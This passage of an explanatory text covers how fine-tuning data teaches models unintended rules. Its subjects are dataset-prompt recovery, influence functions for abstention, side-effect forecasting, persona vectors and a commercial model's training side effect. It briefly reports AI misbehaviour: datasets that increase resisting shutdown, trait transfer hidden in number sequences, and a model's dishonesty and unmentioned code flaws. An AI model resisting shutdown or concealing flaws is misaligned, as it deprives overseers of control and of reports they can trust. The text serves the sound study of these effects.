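$$\min_s \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p(y_i \mid x_i, s)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is a training prompt, *y*ᵢ is its response and *n* is the number of examples. Searching directly over words works badly, so the method, SALVE, first replaces the system prompt's tokens with 128 lists of numbers and adjusts these by gradient descent. It then prompts the model to write out its system prompt. The model writes one sentence at a time, and SALVE keeps the four versions with the lowest loss on a sample of the training data before prompting for the next sentence.

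The main test used number sequences written by a model that had been told to love a particular animal. Fine-tuning on such numbers can pass on the preference, even though a person reading them would see nothing about animals. This effect is called subliminal learning. SALVE produced a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. An earlier method that also asks the model to write out its prompt succeeded 17 times, and seven methods that search for a prompt in other ways never succeeded.

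These prompts can contain invented details. For example, one correctly described flattery but also included a line about being judgmental about carbs. A single prompt may also capture only the most obvious effect of a varied dataset.

SALVE also identified the animal when fine-tuning on the numbers had hardly changed the model's own preference. This makes it useful for checking a dataset before training, but the prompt describes what the data could teach, which may not be what the tuned model learned. With our developer's 300 screened questions, the prompts "answer every question" and "answer if you know, otherwise say you don't" call for the same responses. Any difference in their loss would come from how reliably the model follows each prompt on questions it can answer, and would not show how the tuned model will respond to a question about John Estes.

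## Reading the rule from the training data

SALVE describes a dataset as a whole, but a developer whose tuned model has already failed usually wants to know which examples are responsible. Suppose our developer trains on 300 answered questions and 100 abstentions, and her model still makes up a birth year for John Estes. She could remove one example, retrain, ask about Estes again, and repeat for all 400 examples. This is impractical for a dataset of ordinary size because it takes one training run per example. TURF avoids the retraining by looking for examples whose descriptions resemble the failure, but an example can resemble a failure without having contributed to it.

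### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the result of retraining without doing it. We give example *i* a small extra weight ε in the training loss, let training settle again, and ask how fast some measure *f* of the model's behaviour changes as ε rises from zero. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, use the standard formula:

$$I_f(i) = -\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L_i$$

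Here ∇*L*ᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example *i*, a list of how much that loss would change with each of the model's weights. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign. *H* describes how sharply the average loss over the whole training set curves in each direction. Multiplying by *H*⁻¹ shrinks the step in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving the weights that way would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, and allows a larger step where the loss is flat. ∇*f* converts the change in the weights into a change in behaviour. A positive score means that counting the example slightly more in training would raise *f*, and a negative score means it would lower *f*.

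The formula is accurate for small changes to the training data but can be badly wrong for large ones, as a model with one adjustable number shows. That number, *b*, is the log-odds of saying "I don't know", and it is the same for every question. After training on the developer's 400 examples, the model abstains 25% of the time. If *f* is *b* itself, each abstention has a score of 1/0.25 = 4, and each answer has a score of −1/0.75, or about −1.33. Deleting an example means setting ε to −1/400, so the formula predicts that deleting one abstention will lower *b* by 0.01. Retraining without it lowers *b* by 0.01005. If the developer deletes all 100 abstentions, the formula predicts that the model will still abstain about 11% of the time, but the retrained model will never abstain.

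For a language model, *H* would have a row and a column for every weight, making it far too large to compute, so Luo and colleagues approximate it. They also need a behaviour they can write as a smooth function of the weights. They took 300 questions that call for abstention, mostly ones with a false premise or an answer nobody knows, and wrote a short admission of ignorance for each. Their *f* is the average log-probability the model assigns to these admissions.

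### Deleting examples and rewriting them

They tested the scores on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 data. For each model they picked the 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest. They call these "helpful" and "harmful", meaning helpful or harmful to abstention. In one helpful example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant declines because she is fictional. In one harmful example, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?", and the assistant compares them at length.

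They then retrained each model from the start, either deleting the harmful examples or doubling the weight of the helpful ones. Both changes should have increased abstention, but neither did so reliably. The effects were small, changed direction between models and stages of training, and were no better than those of altering random examples. Other weights didn't help, and altering more examples sometimes moved abstention further in the wrong direction.

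Rewriting the responses worked much better. Luo and colleagues kept the prompts and replaced each response with one of 80 general admissions of ignorance. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model then abstained.

| Model | Original data | 1,600 random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
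| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Replacing the responses instead with statements such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request" reduced abstention. The effect of rewriting also grew steadily as the number of examples increased from 800 to 3,200.

Rewriting an answer as "I don't know" works better than deleting it partly because rewriting also adds an abstention. In the one-number model, deleting an answer raises *b* by about 0.0033, while rewriting it raises *b* by 0.0133, four times as much. If abstentions made up only 1% of the data, rewriting would raise *b* 100 times as much as deleting. But this can't explain why rewriting influential examples did more than rewriting random ones, so the scores evidently do identify prompts where the response matters.

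The models learned to abstain more often but barely improved at choosing when to abstain. OLMo 2 7B chose correctly between answering and abstaining 70.1% of the time before the harmful examples were rewritten and 70.0% afterwards. From the reported figures, we calculate that needless abstentions rose from about 11% to about 24% of the answerable questions. Luo and colleagues call this a minor penalty, but it seems larger than that. They are right that the change was not a general habit of refusing, since it was largest on the two kinds of question used to compute the scores and much smaller on questions with missing details.

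### What it means for an example to cause a rule

The claim that an example caused a model to learn a rule can mean that the model would not have learned the rule without the example, that more copies of the example would have strengthened the rule, or that a different response to the same prompt would have led to different behaviour. In these experiments, the third was true of the influential examples as a group, and there was little support for the other two.

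An influence score is therefore poor evidence that a particular response taught the model a rule. Many examples may teach the same thing, as seems to have happened with Gemini's doubts about the date, and the model can then still learn it from the rest when some are removed. In such a case it makes more sense to attribute the behaviour to the dataset than to any one example.

The scores also depend on the model. Two sizes of OLMo 2 shared 41.5% of their most helpful examples and 49.5% of their most harmful ones. But between 12.5% and 15.2% of the examples that were most harmful for Gemma were among the most helpful for each of the other models, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The same example can apparently encourage abstention in one model and discourage it in another. Still, for the larger models, rewriting examples chosen with the smallest model's scores generally worked much better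 than rewriting random ones, so a developer could use much less computation by scoring examples with the smallest model.

Our developer could use the scores to find examples worth reading. She shouldn't rewrite them without checking them first, though, since the model may be able to answer some of the questions.

### Guessing a side effect before training

Tracing starts after somebody notices a failure. Foreseeing the failure by reading the data would be better, but experts failed to predict emergent misalignment, which suggests that this is hard. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested it on a larger scale in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. The researchers, from the AI research organization Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, built 6,575 datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways a reader might not expect. They used search programs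 to propose datasets of about 150 examples, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the candidates, and kept those that increased one of eight target behaviours. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

Twenty-one machine learning researchers made 168 predictions about 64 of these datasets. They saw ten examples from each dataset, could open the rest of the examples, and chose from a list of the eight behaviours. In 63% of trials, they named a behaviour that the dataset does produce. Most of the datasets produce several of the behaviours, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% of trials.

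The 86% figure overstates how well the model does this. When it missed the behaviour that a dataset was built to produce, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets also increase. Someone who gave that answer every time would have done slightly better than the researchers. If we count only the intended behaviour, the model was right 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, against 12.5% for guessing. So the model does seem to find information in the data that people miss.

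The rule is also harder to read from these datasets than from ordinary ones, because the search favoured datasets whose side effects other models failed to predict. But the test was easier than real life in one respect, because it supplied a list of eight behaviours, one of which was sure to appear, and a developer has no such list.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given failure, such as sycophancy. This is closer to the question a developer faces. On a test set with equal numbers of yes and no cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, no better than chance. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour ranked the cases worse than chance. GPT-5.6 Sol is apparently much better at picking the most likely side effect from a list than at judging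 whether a particular one will appear.

Chen and colleagues got better results by splitting the task. Their system uses four numbers:

- how often the failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the dataset pushes toward that failure, in the judgement of a model that searches the data
- how strongly the dataset pushes toward any failure
- how often the target model already fails in this way

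A simple statistical model, fitted to earlier runs, combines these numbers. The researchers tested it on datasets that were not used to fit it and on five models more capable than any in the earlier runs. It was right 69.7% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.80. It gives almost all the weight to the third number, so it is better at recognizing a generally bad dataset than at predicting which failure the dataset will cause.

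### Screening data with persona vectors

A forecast can also come from the model's internal activity. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a written description of the trait. A model uses the description to generate responses that show the trait and responses that show its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two groups.

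To screen a dataset, the developer compares the training responses with what the untuned model would have written:

$$\text{projection difference} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, \hat{y}_i)\big)\cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here *h* is the average activation over a response, *y*ᵢ is the training response to prompt *x*ᵢ, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the untuned model's own response. A large positive value means the data would shift the model toward the trait. Computing the difference for each example separately can expose examples that a model reading the text would judge harmless.

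In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested how well this kind of information predicts the effects of training. They fine-tuned four base models on 49 separate values, such as those in Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, and measured how each run changed the model's adherence to 66 values. They then compared pairs of values by the similarity of their vectors. With the best activation-based methods, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had a correlation of 0.05, which makes it almost useless for predicting what else training on a value will change. A correlation of 0.45 is useful for ranking risks, but it leaves about four-fifths of the variation in the ranks unexplained.

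Persona vectors can also miss the trait that matters. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight of them, including one for hallucination, to compare two ways of teaching a model the same seven false facts. All eight separated held-out examples of their traits perfectly, but only the sycophancy vector distinguished the two sets of training data on every fact. The hallucination result stayed near zero, and the evil result was in the wrong direction for three facts. The method measures only traits that someone chose in advance, so it can miss a failure that nobody expected.

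I doubt that a hallucination vector would reveal the risk in our developer's 300 screened questions. The base model already answers them correctly, so its own responses would nearly match the training responses, and the projection difference would be close to zero. The data would look harmless, but the model could still learn from them to answer every question. Even if the set included questions the base model couldn't answer, its own responses to them would often be fabrications, which would hide some of the difference.

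### From one field to another

If a developer has already trained a model, she may be able to predict its behaviour in one field from its behaviour in another. For unsafe advice, the line that Mukherjee and colleagues found for each pair of fields has the equation

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where *p*<sub>in</sub> is the rate of unsafe responses in the field of the training data, *p*<sub>out</sub> is the rate in another field, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, a model that is unsafe on 50% of medical questions would be unsafe on about 31% of questions in the other field, and one that is unsafe on 90% of medical questions would be unsafe on about 70%.

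For each of the 14 pairs of fields in the main comparison, covering both unsafe advice and sycophancy, one line accounted for at least 90% of the variation across models and training settings. The line predicted models left out of the fit less well, accounting for a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy, which spread to other fields at nearly the full rate, but only 67% for unsafe advice. The Olmo model was a clear exception for one pair. After training on extreme sports advice, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

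This regularity is useful, but a developer can't apply it from the training data alone. She has to train the model and measure *p*<sub>in</sub>, and someone has to have tested earlier models in both fields to find α and β. Mukherjee and colleagues did not study fabrication. If fabrication behaves like unsafe advice, a developer could estimate how often her model makes up biographical facts from how often it makes up geographical ones. However, a line fitted to models that follow the answer-always rule may not hold for a model that follows a surface cue.

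### A side effect in a commercial model

Anthropic found a side effect of this kind in Claude Opus 4.7. According to the *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, meaning other AI systems that try to exploit it. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out when training Opus 4.8.

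The change had a drawback. In Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. Andon Labs found no clear instances of the misconduct seen in other recent models, but Opus 4.8 was easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

| Effort setting | Opus 4.7, final balance | Opus 4.8, final balance |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
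| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 was more honest in other areas. Anthropic reports in its announcement that Opus 4.8 is about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. We can't attribute all of that improvement to the missing training, because much else changed between the two models and Anthropic doesn't describe an experiment that isolates the training's effect.

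The case resembles deletion in the abstention experiments, except that here deletion seems to have worked, presumably because little else in the training taught the same behaviour. But the deleted training taught bargaining and dishonesty together, so removing it reduced both. Anthropic is now working on training that improves business ability without the misconduct, which is closer to rewriting the examples than deleting them.

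Ye and colleagues cite this as a side effect that was discovered only after the model's release. Most readers wouldn't see a dataset for business skills as a risk to honesty, although it's easy to see afterwards how it could be one, because someone who negotiates hard may bluff.

### Can a forecast replace a test?

Forecasts made with current methods can't replace testing. In Chen and colleagues' test set, about 22% of the combinations of model, dataset and failure turned out badly. If their system makes errors equally often in both directions, a forecast of "no problem" lowers the estimated risk from 22% to about 11%, and a forecast of trouble raises it to about 39%. Few developers would release a model with an estimated risk of 11% when they could test it instead. Chen and colleagues present forecasting as a complement to testing.

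Acting on the forecasts has had mixed results too. When Chen and colleagues removed the examples their system flagged in a real chat dataset, the tuned models usually gave fewer misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions. In open-ended conversations, removing the examples had little advantage over keeping all the data.

Better forecasters will probably come, but some uncertainty will remain because the random seed can decide which rule a model learns when several fit the examples. Ye and colleagues found that some side effects did not appear when they trained the same model on the same data again. Results also vary between models. Of their datasets, 72% produced the intended side effect in all five of the other models they tried, but this fell to 53% among datasets whose effect every forecasting model had failed to predict. Testing the finished model shows what it does, while even a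 perfect forecaster who saw only the data could give no more than a probability.

Reinforcement learning makes this even harder, because the responses that training rewards don't exist until the model writes them. A forecaster can read the prompts and the scoring rule, but not the responses that will score highly. Chen and colleagues' benchmark covers only supervised fine-tuning.

A forecast is still useful before training, when the data is easy to change, and it can suggest which tests to run. Our developer can do the most informative checks for her problem without a forecaster, by counting the training answers that go beyond the base model's knowledge and looking for examples that separate the rules she cares about. But she still has to ask a particular model about Benedict to find out what it learned.
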